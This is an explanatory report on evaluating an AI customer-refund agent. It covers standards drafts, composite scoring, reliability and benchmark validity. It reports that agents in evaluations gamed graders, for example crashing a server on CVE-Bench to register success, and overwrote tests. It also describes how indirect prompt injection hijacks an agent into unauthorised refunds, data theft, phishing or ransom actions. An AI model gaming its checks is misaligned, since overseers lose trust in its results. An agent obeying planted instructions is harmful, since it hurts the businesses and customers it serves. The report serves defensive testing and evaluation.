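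The criticism is also a little unfair to ITU's own work. ITU approved F.748.46, with its formulas, 14 months before it registered Y.EI-AIS in May 2026. Different study groups are responsible for the two texts, and the entry for Y.EI-AIS doesn't mention F.748.46 or the group behind it. The Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and CAICT proposed Y.EI-AIS in April. Only ITU members can open ITU's *Proposal to initiate a new work item* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it discusses F.748.46.

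The second draft, ITU's *Assessment criteria for artificial intelligence agents* (F.ACAIA-B, 2026), may matter more to the shop. It is a framework for benchmarking agents of all kinds in a "consistent, reproducible, and comparable manner". It covers task performance as well as general capabilities, so it may fill the gap left by the headings of F.748.46. Baidu and China Mobile support it, and two of its five editors also edited F.748.46. ITU's target date is January 2028.

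Current tests lack comparability more than anything else. Du complains that benchmarks for network agents use incompatible tasks, checks and indicators, so people can't reuse the tests or compare the results. A common format would help, but results still wouldn't be comparable if each evaluator wrote their own tasks. To make them comparable, F.ACAIA-B would have to specify the tasks, or at least their difficulty.

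### How weights choose the winner

Once the shop has a dozen indicators for several agents, it will be tempted to combine each agent's indicators into one score. The usual method is a weighted average, in which the evaluator multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights total 1.

Suppose agent A scores 0.95 on capability and 0.60 on security, while agent B scores 0.80 and 0.85. With equal weights, A's combined score is 0.775 (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) and B's is 0.825. With a weight of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on security, A's is 0.88 and B's is 0.81.

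| Weight on capability | Weight on security | Agent A | Agent B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.775 | 0.825 | B |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.819 | 0.819 | Tie |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | A |

The agents tie when capability has a weight of 0.625. Buyers will choose A if they give capability more weight than that and B if they give it less. A buyer learns more from this tipping point than from either total, because they only have to decide whether their weight for capability is above or below it.

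The difficulty of each test also affects how much it influences the ranking, though the stated weights don't show this. If the evaluator replaced the security test with an easier one on which A scored 0.90 and B scored 0.96, equal weights would give A 0.925 overall and B 0.88. A would then win, even though the agents and weights were the same. The easier test would narrow the security gap from 0.25 to 0.06, so the difference in capability would decide the result.

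A composite can also have hidden weights when its formula shows none. The level test in the 2026 SAIAS draft uses this formula:

T = 100 × (total points scored ÷ total points available)

Each test item has a maximum number of points, and the evaluator should write at least ten items for each requirement, with more for the important ones. The number of items and the points for each therefore determine how much weight each requirement carries. An agent passes if T is above a threshold that the evaluator sets in advance, which must be at least 80 and should be higher when safety or expertise matters more.

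Level 3 has 23 requirements, three of which concern managing security risks. If each requirement had ten equally weighted items, the test would have 230 items. An agent that failed all 30 security items and passed everything else would score 200 ÷ 230 × 100, or 87, and pass at the minimum threshold.

The same problem affects completion. Level 3 requires, among other things, a success rate of at least 95%, but evaluators use only T to decide whether an agent passes, so an agent could miss the 95% and still reach the level. Also, level 1 describes agents with success rates below 70% and level 2 starts at 85%, so an agent that completes 78% of its tasks fits neither.

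SAIAS partly addresses this by requiring the evaluator to deduct points for harmful actions, such as maliciously deleting data or leaking private information. The evaluator may also fail an agent outright for anything illegal. But the draft doesn't set the size of the deductions, which can determine whether an agent passes. If each of the shop's 200 requests is worth one point, the refund agent's 174 completed requests give it a score of 87. Suppose the shop counts the five invalid payments and the four double payments as harmful actions. Deducting one point for each leaves the agent with 165 points and a passing score of 82.5, while deducting two points for each leaves it with 156 points and a failing score of 78.

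### Whether to publish one overall score

The best argument for a single score is that buyers need a usable way to compare products. SAIAS says that without an accepted measure, the market is confused and users struggle to choose. The owner of a small shop is unlikely to study 22 indicators for each of six products. Without an overall score, each vendor will advertise whichever indicator makes its agent look best, and buyers will compare one vendor's completion rate with another's speed. Anyone who publishes an overall score also has to state its weights, which people can then dispute.

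But the publisher of a score has to choose one set of weights for buyers with different needs. Agent A might suit a company that wants help drafting internal reports, where few outsiders could attack it. The refund agent reads messages from strangers and can pay them money, so the shop should prefer B, and a public ranking that put A first would mislead it. Vendors would also work on whichever component raised their score most easily, which might not be the one that mattered most to customers.

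A single score is also less comparable than it appears. Under SAIAS, evaluators can adjust the weights and the threshold to suit each business, which is sensible for choosing an agent but undermines comparisons between businesses. The difference between an 86 from one evaluation and an 82 from another may come from the tests, the weights or the agents.

One alternative is to publish a profile, in which each ability keeps its own score. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does this for AI in general. Its indicators, still in a trial version, describe levels of ability in nine domains, such as language, problem solving and vision, and compare each with human skills, so readers can see where a system is strong and where it is weak. In its 2025 draft, SAIAS suggests publishing a chart of the separate scores, a weighted total with a ranking, and a detailed report. That is a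 reasonable compromise if readers get all three, but a ranking is easy to quote by itself, and most people will probably see only the ranking.

Switching to a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, penalizes a low score more heavily, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 it still puts A ahead, by 0.87 to 0.81. Minimum scores are more effective. If the shop requires at least 0.80 on security, A is ruled out regardless of its capability or the weights.

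Publishers should therefore always release the separate scores and treat any overall score as one example of how to combine them. A buyer can reasonably use an overall score for its own decision, as long as it sets the minimum scores and the weights before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who already prefers A can look for weights that favour it.

The shop might require a refund agent to have a completion rate of at least 85% and a wrong-payment rate of no more than 2%, then choose the agent with the lowest cost per completed task among those that pass. The agent in the example meets the first condition with 87% but fails the second because it paid 10% of the invalid claims. The shop should send it back to the vendor with the logs of those five payments.

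## Testing how the agent withstands attack

The five invalid claims the refund agent paid came from scripted customers who simply asked for money they weren't owed. Real attackers may also try to take control of the agent. A security test runs such attacks in the sandbox and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### How an attacker hijacks the refund agent

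Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means making an agent follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. Suppose the shop's checkout has a box for delivery notes. An attacker buys a kettle and writes instructions for the agent in the box. Later, the attacker asks the agent an ordinary question about the order. When the agent looks up the order, the model receives the note along with the rest of the record. The model may then treat the note as an instruction and call the refund tool.

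The attack can work because the model receives the shop's instructions and the delivery note as one text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The scaffold can label the note as untrusted, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

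A customer can also type the instructions straight into the chat, which is called direct prompt injection. The shop needs to test both routes. The hidden route matters more when the attacker is not the user. For example, if the shop let outside sellers write product descriptions, a dishonest seller could plant instructions that make the agent refuse refunds to honest buyers.

The victim may not notice an attack, because the agent's reply may not reveal it. For example, the agent can tell the customer that the parcel arrived on Tuesday and issue a refund in the same turn.

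The shop's limits still apply to a hijacked agent. The payment system will hold a £150 refund, or a refund to a new card, for staff to approve. It will not stop a £40 refund to the attacker's card for a kettle that works, because it looks like any other refund.

### Other threats

ITU's drafts on agent security name several threats besides hijacking. Four of them apply to the refund agent:

- Tool misuse: the agent uses a permitted tool for a harmful purpose, such as refunding an order that does not qualify.
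- Corrupted memory: an attacker plants a false entry in one conversation that affects decisions in later ones. The shop avoids most of this by deleting the agent's memory after each conversation, but notes in the order database survive.
- Excess privilege: the agent has rights that its task does not require. If it could also change customers' bank details, a hijacking would do far more damage.
- Data leakage: the agent reveals another customer's name, address or orders.

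One attack can involve all four. Hijacking is a way in, misuse and leakage are results, and privilege affects how bad the results are. The tester should therefore use separate columns to record how each attack entered and what it achieved, because otherwise they may count one successful attack as three.

The record should also show whether there was an attacker. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. A hijacked refund agent follows an attacker's instructions, so a shop that counts only control incidents would miss the hijacking.

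### What ITU plans to measure

Two ITU drafts on the security of agents in general would complement each other. *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent* (X.S-AIA, 2025) will identify threats to each of an agent's four functions, set requirements, and suggest protective measures. *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent* (XSTR.sem-AIA, 2025) will define security indicators for the same four functions and recommend a test method for each indicator.

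ITU's target dates are March 2027 for the requirements (X.S-AIA) and December 2027 for the test methods. That order makes sense because the tests depend on the requirements. In its summary of XSTR.sem-AIA, ITU says that existing standards already describe agents' security needs, but its own text on them is unfinished. If X.S-AIA is late, the editors of the test methods will have to choose indicators before the requirements are settled. Two editors work on both drafts, which should help keep them consistent.

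ITU has not published the indicators, the test methods, the attacks to use or any pass marks. The entries in the table below are all illustrations of what such a set might contain for the refund agent.

| Function | Possible attack | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | Instructions hidden in a delivery note or photo | Share of attempts in which the agent treats them as instructions |
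| Planning | Pressure to skip the policy check | Share of attempts in which the agent pays without the check |
| Memory | A false entry planted in an earlier conversation | Share of false entries that change a later decision |
| Action | A request for a forbidden payment | Share of forbidden calls that the payment system carries out |

A hijacking usually passes through several of the agent's functions. The delivery note enters through perception, changes the plan and leads to an action. An agent might recognise planted instructions in a simple reading test and still follow them halfway through a long conversation, so the evaluator also needs to test complete attacks, from the planted note to the payment records.

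### What came of the US request for information

The US government began by asking for methods to measure and improve the security of AI agents. In January 2026, CAISI, the NIST centre behind the AI Agent Standards Initiative, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The request drew over 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups asked NIST for reference implementations (working examples to copy) and for a guide to how any new advice fits with NIST's existing publications.

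*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the first result of that request, found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security are holding back their adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards, but the summary does not give evaluators a test to run.

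In November, NIST published a more useful text, a draft classification of attacks on AI systems called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026). It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by when they happen in the system's life. The draft continues an older NIST series, but NIST (2026) says that this edition focuses on agents and has a new index of attacks on them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. Laboratories could use the index to name attacks consistently, which would make their reports easier to compare, but they would still have to choose the attacks and decide how to count successes.

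### The US hijacking tests

CAISI had already run its own hijacking tests, which it published in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The centre used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each test, the agent receives a legitimate task from a user and comes across data containing an attack designed to make it carry out a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

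The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US centre and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on some workspace tasks and measured them on others, so the 81% was not a result of tailoring the attacks to the test tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers had not used to develop them.

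A buyer who had seen only the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk. Both figures depend on who was attacking and how hard they tried, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

AgentDojo's list of malicious tasks also had gaps. CAISI added tasks in which the agent runs an attacker's program, sends out large amounts of a user's data, or emails personalised phishing messages to everyone the user is meeting. It could frequently get the agent to do all three. CAISI also had to fix bugs in the existing tests, even though AgentDojo was one of the leading tools of its kind.

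CAISI then looked at five malicious tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but rates for individual tasks were far above or below it. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and serious consequences. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often, but could do so much harm that even a low rate is still a concern. An average gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand, so a standard should require a result for each task.

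### Why repeated attempts matter

A model can respond differently to the same input, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average attack success rate across the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%.

The arithmetic is simple if attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability:

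1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attack attempt independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.9^25, or about 7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 93%.

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 25 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 12% | 39% |
| 2% | 6% | 40% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. If all of CAISI's attempts had been independent with the same 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would have succeeded for almost every attack. Only 80% of the attacks succeeded within 25 attempts. Some combinations of attack and task hardly ever work, however often the attacker tries. The formula can therefore overstate the danger from repeating one attack, so the tester should measure repeated attempts directly where possible. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure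 could do better than the formula predicts.

The shop can control the number of attempts more easily than the success rate. If staff take over an order after three conversations about it, an attacker with a 10% chance of success per conversation has a 27% chance on that order rather than 93%. The attacker can place more orders, but each one costs money and leaves a record.

### The joint exercise of 2025

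*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom tested agents together with the European Commission in 2025. The main purpose was to learn how to test agents, and the report does not name the models. The network of institutes first published the exercise at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

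Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models, a larger closed one (A) and a smaller open one (B), acted as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and every tool was simulated. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user was honest but a tool returned data containing malicious instructions. A third group had no attacker, but the request was vague or unwittingly risky.

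Model A passed 46% of its tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation without tools, the highest pass rates were around 99%. The models and topics were different, so the gap is only a rough sign that safe behaviour is harder for agents.

A 46% pass rate in these tests does not mean that attackers would succeed 54% of the time, because agents could also fail for other reasons. The testers marked an agent as failing if it ignored the malicious instructions but also refused the honest user's task. Technical failures lowered the score too, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

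Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that both agents were harder to hijack in Farsi than in English when the user was honest. The team attributed this to the models being worse at following the planted Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. An organization that tests its agent in several languages should therefore check task completion in each one before treating a low attack success rate as evidence of safety.

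Across all the tasks, the institutes found no consistent pattern by language. Model A was safer in English, but Model B was not. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence that an agent will be safe with the shop's French customers.

The exercise also tested whether other AI models could mark the results. One judge model disagreed with human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually too lenient. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Human markers failed these agents because they had partly complied, but some judge models passed them. Testers need a judge model less for the refund agent than for most agents, because its payment records show whether money moved.

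The UK led a second part, which tested how well agents solve hacking challenges. This measured their ability to attack rather than withstand attack, but the lessons on method apply to both. Two models made ten attempts at each task. On one benchmark, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half the tasks (49% for one model and 57% for the other), so a single run would have been misleading. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

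Faults in the test environment were common. Logs from one benchmark showed signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In capability tests, faults like these make an agent look weaker than it is, but in hijacking tests they make it look more secure, because an attack stopped by a broken tool counts as resistance by the agent.

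Seah and colleagues advise testers to build realistic tools, to agree early on how to mark ambiguous tasks, and to examine the agent's steps as well as the outcome. They recommend separate pass rates for each kind of risk. The South Korean and Singaporean institutes also jointly tested whether agents can complete tasks in settings such as customer service without leaking sensitive data, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*.

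### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The joint exercise used tasks written in advance, whereas a public competition can show what happens when hundreds of people adapt their attacks as they go. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, hosted by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To win, participants generally had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final reply.

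Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that call tools, the type most like the refund agent, were the most vulnerable, with a rate of 4.8% across all models. The rate was 3.1% for agents that operate a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. The share of scenarios in which an attack worked is arguably more useful to a shop than the share of successful attempts, because an attacker who finds one working method can reuse it.

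Participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, so the success rate here also depends on whether all attempts or only submissions are counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

The 81% that CAISI measured on an older Claude model was the success rate of the single best attack after refinement, whereas the competition's 0.5% covers every attempt on Opus 4.5, including first tries and failed experiments. The two figures are therefore not comparable, and the gap between them doesn't show that hijacking is nearly solved.

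The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But attackers could not continue the conversation and adapt to the agent's replies, as a customer of the shop could. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and in later tests one model resisted attacks slightly better with it on.

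Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the authors, and their companies' models were among those tested. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes deliberate favouritism in the attacks unlikely. The companies' involvement is still a reason to want independent tests as well.

More capable models were not reliably more secure. The correlation between models' scores on a science test and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. The shop can't assume that its vendor's newest model, or the one with the best completion rate, will resist attacks.

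A model's country of origin is also an unreliable guide. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents using the most secure model tested from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using leading US models. The announcement does not give the two rates, which could be 6% and 0.5% or 60% and 5%. The US models CAISI tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the competition, DeepSeek's model failed in every scenario it faced, but so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, an American model that had the highest attack success rate of all.

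### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A test set made of attacks on weak models would therefore give a strong model like Opus 4.5 a perfect score, even though people had beaten Opus 4.5 dozens of times.

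The replay also included Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not taken part in the contest. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against it, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is probably a real improvement, but nobody had yet designed attacks for the new model. The Claude model in CAISI's test had a similarly low rate of 11% before the testers began to adapt their attacks.

Fixed sets lose value mainly because developers learn to block well-known attacks, sometimes by training models on them, and attackers move on to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was 0%. They published only 95 of the successful attacks and plan to repeat the contest with new scenarios. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing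 because real attackers tailor their methods to each target.

There is also a theoretical case against relying on a single round of testing. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. According to NIST, the proof supports a move to monitoring AI systems and updating their security continuously.

Even the competition's results are ageing, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), among the latest public work, presents an adaptive method based on a study of 14 models. The method isolates one variable at a time, so a tester can tell whether a change in the score came from, say, the model or the place where the attacker hid the instructions.

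### What a standard could specify instead

A good argument for a fixed set of attacks is that anyone can repeat the test and compare the results. Two laboratories that invent their own attacks may reach different scores for the same agent. In the competition, a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so hiring a different team of testers could change a score considerably.

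A standard could keep a small fixed set as a minimum check that old weaknesses have not returned, and specify the rest of the test as a procedure. A list of attacks that ITU settled in December 2027 could be out of date within months, whereas a procedure would last longer. It should set out:

1. what the attacker knows and can change, such as the delivery note but not the shop's instructions;
2. the attacker's goals, with a separate result for each;
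3. the testers' effort, in hours of skilled work and number of attempts, including time to adapt attacks to this agent;
4. a group of tasks that the testers see only after they have finished writing their attacks;
5. how to count a success, and how many attempts each attack gets;
6. how many honest requests the agent must still complete during the attacks, since an agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure and useless;
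7. an expiry date for the result, and the changes that require a new test.

The standard could also require every laboratory to run its attacks on the same reference agent, so that results are easier to compare. If one laboratory breaks the reference agent in 40% of attempts and another in 10%, readers will know that the second laboratory's low score for the shop's agent may reflect weaker attackers.

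To use such a procedure, the shop might have two experienced testers spend a week developing attacks and then make 100 attempts at each of three goals, half through delivery notes and half through the chat. The results are invented.

| Attacker's goal | Attempts | Model made the forbidden call | Call went through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on a claim that the policy excludes | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Refund to a different card | 100 | 9 | 0 |
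| Another customer's order details | 100 | 3 | 0 |

The attacks succeeded in 12 of 300 attempts, or 4%, but this average hides an important difference between the goals. The payment system and the order database stopped every attack on two of the goals and none on the first. The shop should still ask the vendor about the 12 calls that its systems blocked, since one wrongly set permission could have let them through.

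Of the 12 successful attacks, 9 came through delivery notes and 3 through the chat. The agent doesn't need delivery notes to decide on a refund, so the scaffold can remove them before the model sees the order. This blocks every attack through delivery notes, however the model would have responded to them. Dziemian and colleagues recommend building this kind of protection into the system around the model because the same few attack templates worked on models from several developers.

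The chat attacks remain, and succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts (6%). At that rate, if attempts are independent, an attacker who could try 25 times would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. Passing each order to staff after three conversations would reduce this to 17%. The attacker could then gain at most £100 on one order, and the shop has to decide whether to accept that risk or have staff approve more refunds.

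## Checking that the scores are valid and repeatable

The refund agent completed 87% of its scripted requests, and attacks on it succeeded 4% of the time. The shop can rely on these figures only if the test scored each case correctly and would give similar results if repeated.

### Success checks that pass the wrong agent

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a test can fail. A test lacks task validity if an agent can complete the task without the ability under test, or can't complete it despite having that ability. It lacks outcome validity if the scoring counts failed attempts as successes or successful attempts as failures. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks, wrote an Agentic Benchmark Checklist, and applied it to ten of them. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all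 ten had gaps in how they reported results.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Serves airline customers | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer | Writes software | The agent can overwrite the tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | About 31 points too high |
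| WebArena | Uses websites | Loose text matching, and an AI grader that accepts empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome part | Operates a web browser | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |

An agent that does nothing scored 38% on the airline benchmark, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers in the benchmark ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the check only confirms that the database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes.

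The shop's own test has the same weakness. Fifty of its 200 scripts contain claims that the agent should refuse, so an agent that never acts would pass all 50. It would pass another 30 if the check didn't look for the handover to staff, for a total of 40%. An agent that pays every claim would pass at least the 120 valid ones, or 60%. The shop should run both trivial agents and report their scores beside the real agent's, because 87% is less impressive when a trivial agent can score 60%.

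Answer keys can be wrong too. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and agents' accuracy rose significantly when the paper counted only the other 26. To catch such errors, the shop can write a short program that carries out the correct steps for each script. If that program fails a script, either the answer key or the test environment is wrong. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in early runs. An easy task that every agent fails may be impossible, and agents that pass only the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

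The ten benchmarks were popular ones rather than a random sample, and their maintainers may have fixed some faults since 2025. But the problem persists. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had recently verified one benchmark and judged three to be flawed. It could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

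### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers. The usual sign is a high score on published questions and a much lower one on new questions of similar difficulty.

Benchmark tasks can also leak into an agent's scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested a ready-made agent from τ-bench's official repository and had to discard the results after discovering that the agent's built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark.

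The main remedy is to keep the test questions secret. NIST began an evaluation programme with hidden test data in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, but it will initially cover models that process images and text. The shop can keep its own scripts from the vendor, except those revealed by the logs it is sending of the five invalid claims that the agent paid. Once the vendor has worked on those five, passing them is weak evidence of how the agent handles other claims, so the shop should replace them with new ones.

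If the shop also adjusts the agent's instructions, it should do so on scripts that it won't use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government institutes behind the 2025 joint exercise, suggests a rule of thumb in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. That would leave the shop only 40 to 60 scripts for the final score, so it would do better to write extra scripts for tuning.

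Agents can also look up or fake an answer during the test. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI described a search of the centre's old transcripts for two kinds of cheating: solution contamination, where the agent finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On a private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a specific flaw in a server, some agents instead crashed the server by flooding it with traffic. At least 4.8% of the transcripts from that benchmark contained a success due to cheating, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for each kind of cheating found on two other benchmarks. A rate of 4.8% could reverse the ranking of two agents with similar scores, though the lower rates would hardly change an average.

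The refund agent has no internet access in the sandbox and cannot edit the tests. It could still find a shortcut if the shop gave all the invalid claims order numbers above 2000, or left a field called "expected result" in the order records. The shop should check for patterns like these and read a sample of successful runs as well as the failures. An AI model can search the logs for suspicious cases, but a person should confirm what it finds.

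### Checking an AI grader

The payment records can't show whether the refund agent gave a customer the true reason for a refusal, so the replies themselves have to be marked. With thousands to mark, the shop may want to use an AI model. It should check the model's marking before relying on it, because AI judges were often too lenient in the joint exercise.

The network advises comparing the grader's marks with people's marks on a representative sample. Suppose a member of staff marks 100 replies and finds 80 good and 20 bad. The AI grader passes 78 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. It agrees with the person on 90 replies, compared with 80 for a grader that passed everything, but it misses 40% of the bad replies.

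The shop can use the sample to correct later scores:

True share of good replies = (share the grader passes − 0.40) ÷ (0.975 − 0.40)

Here 0.40 is the share of bad replies that the grader passes, and 0.975 is the share of good replies that it passes. If the grader passes 90% of the next 1,000 replies, about 87% of the 1,000 are actually good. Because the sample has only 20 bad replies, 0.40 is a rough estimate, and the shop should have staff mark more bad replies before relying on the correction. The shop also needs to repeat the comparison if it changes the grading model or the model's instructions.

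### The same model in a different scaffold

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they compared a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on one about fixing software. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

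The choice of scaffold can also change which model scores higher. On a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models scored higher with the BrowserUse scaffold, and OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct. One pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 to test and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. These pairings used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

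The effect of settings is less predictable. Raising a model's reasoning effort, the amount of work it does before answering, gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Some suppliers also replaced a model with a different version under the same name, without notice. The study's rankings are out of date because its models were released in 2025 or earlier, but there is no evidence that newer models are unaffected by the scaffold.

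A vendor could therefore test the refund agent in a scaffold that checks every answer three times, then sell the shop a cheaper version that checks once, so the 87% score would not apply to the product the shop bought. The test report has to identify the scaffold as precisely as the model, and the shop should compare both with what the vendor installs. The report should also record token counts (the amount of text the model processes) as well as costs, because prices change quickly. When Kapoor and colleagues wrote, the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

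### Repeating each task

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task and the trials are independent, it completes the task eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. Researchers call this pass^8. Pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, which for this agent is almost 100%. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep one that works. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs pass^8, because all eight customers who return cracked kettles should get their money back.

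Two agents with the same average score can have very different pass^8 scores. Suppose agent C always completes the same 80 of 100 requests and always fails the other 20, while agent D has an 80% chance of completing any request on each run. Both average 80%, but C completes 80% of the requests in all eight runs and D only about 17%. The shop could send C's 20 difficult requests to staff, but it could not predict which requests D would fail.

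*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes an indicator that separates the two:

Outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0. Agent C's consistency is 1 and agent D's is 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the indicator is useful only alongside the completion rate.

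The researchers ran 15 models five times on each task and found low outcome consistency in all of them. They had switched off deliberate randomness where possible, but results still varied, probably because of small differences in how the supplier's computers process each request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, although it improved more on customer service than on open-ended research tasks. The study used only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other agents may behave differently.

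Mercor, a company that makes a benchmark of professional work, ran each task four times (Mercor, 2026). The most consistent model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs. Some comparable models had a higher pass@4, the share of tasks completed in at least one of four runs, so a buyer who looked only at that score would have preferred a less consistent model.

### The error on a score

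Even a correct test gives an uncertain score, because it samples only some of the requests that customers might make. For a score p on n independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

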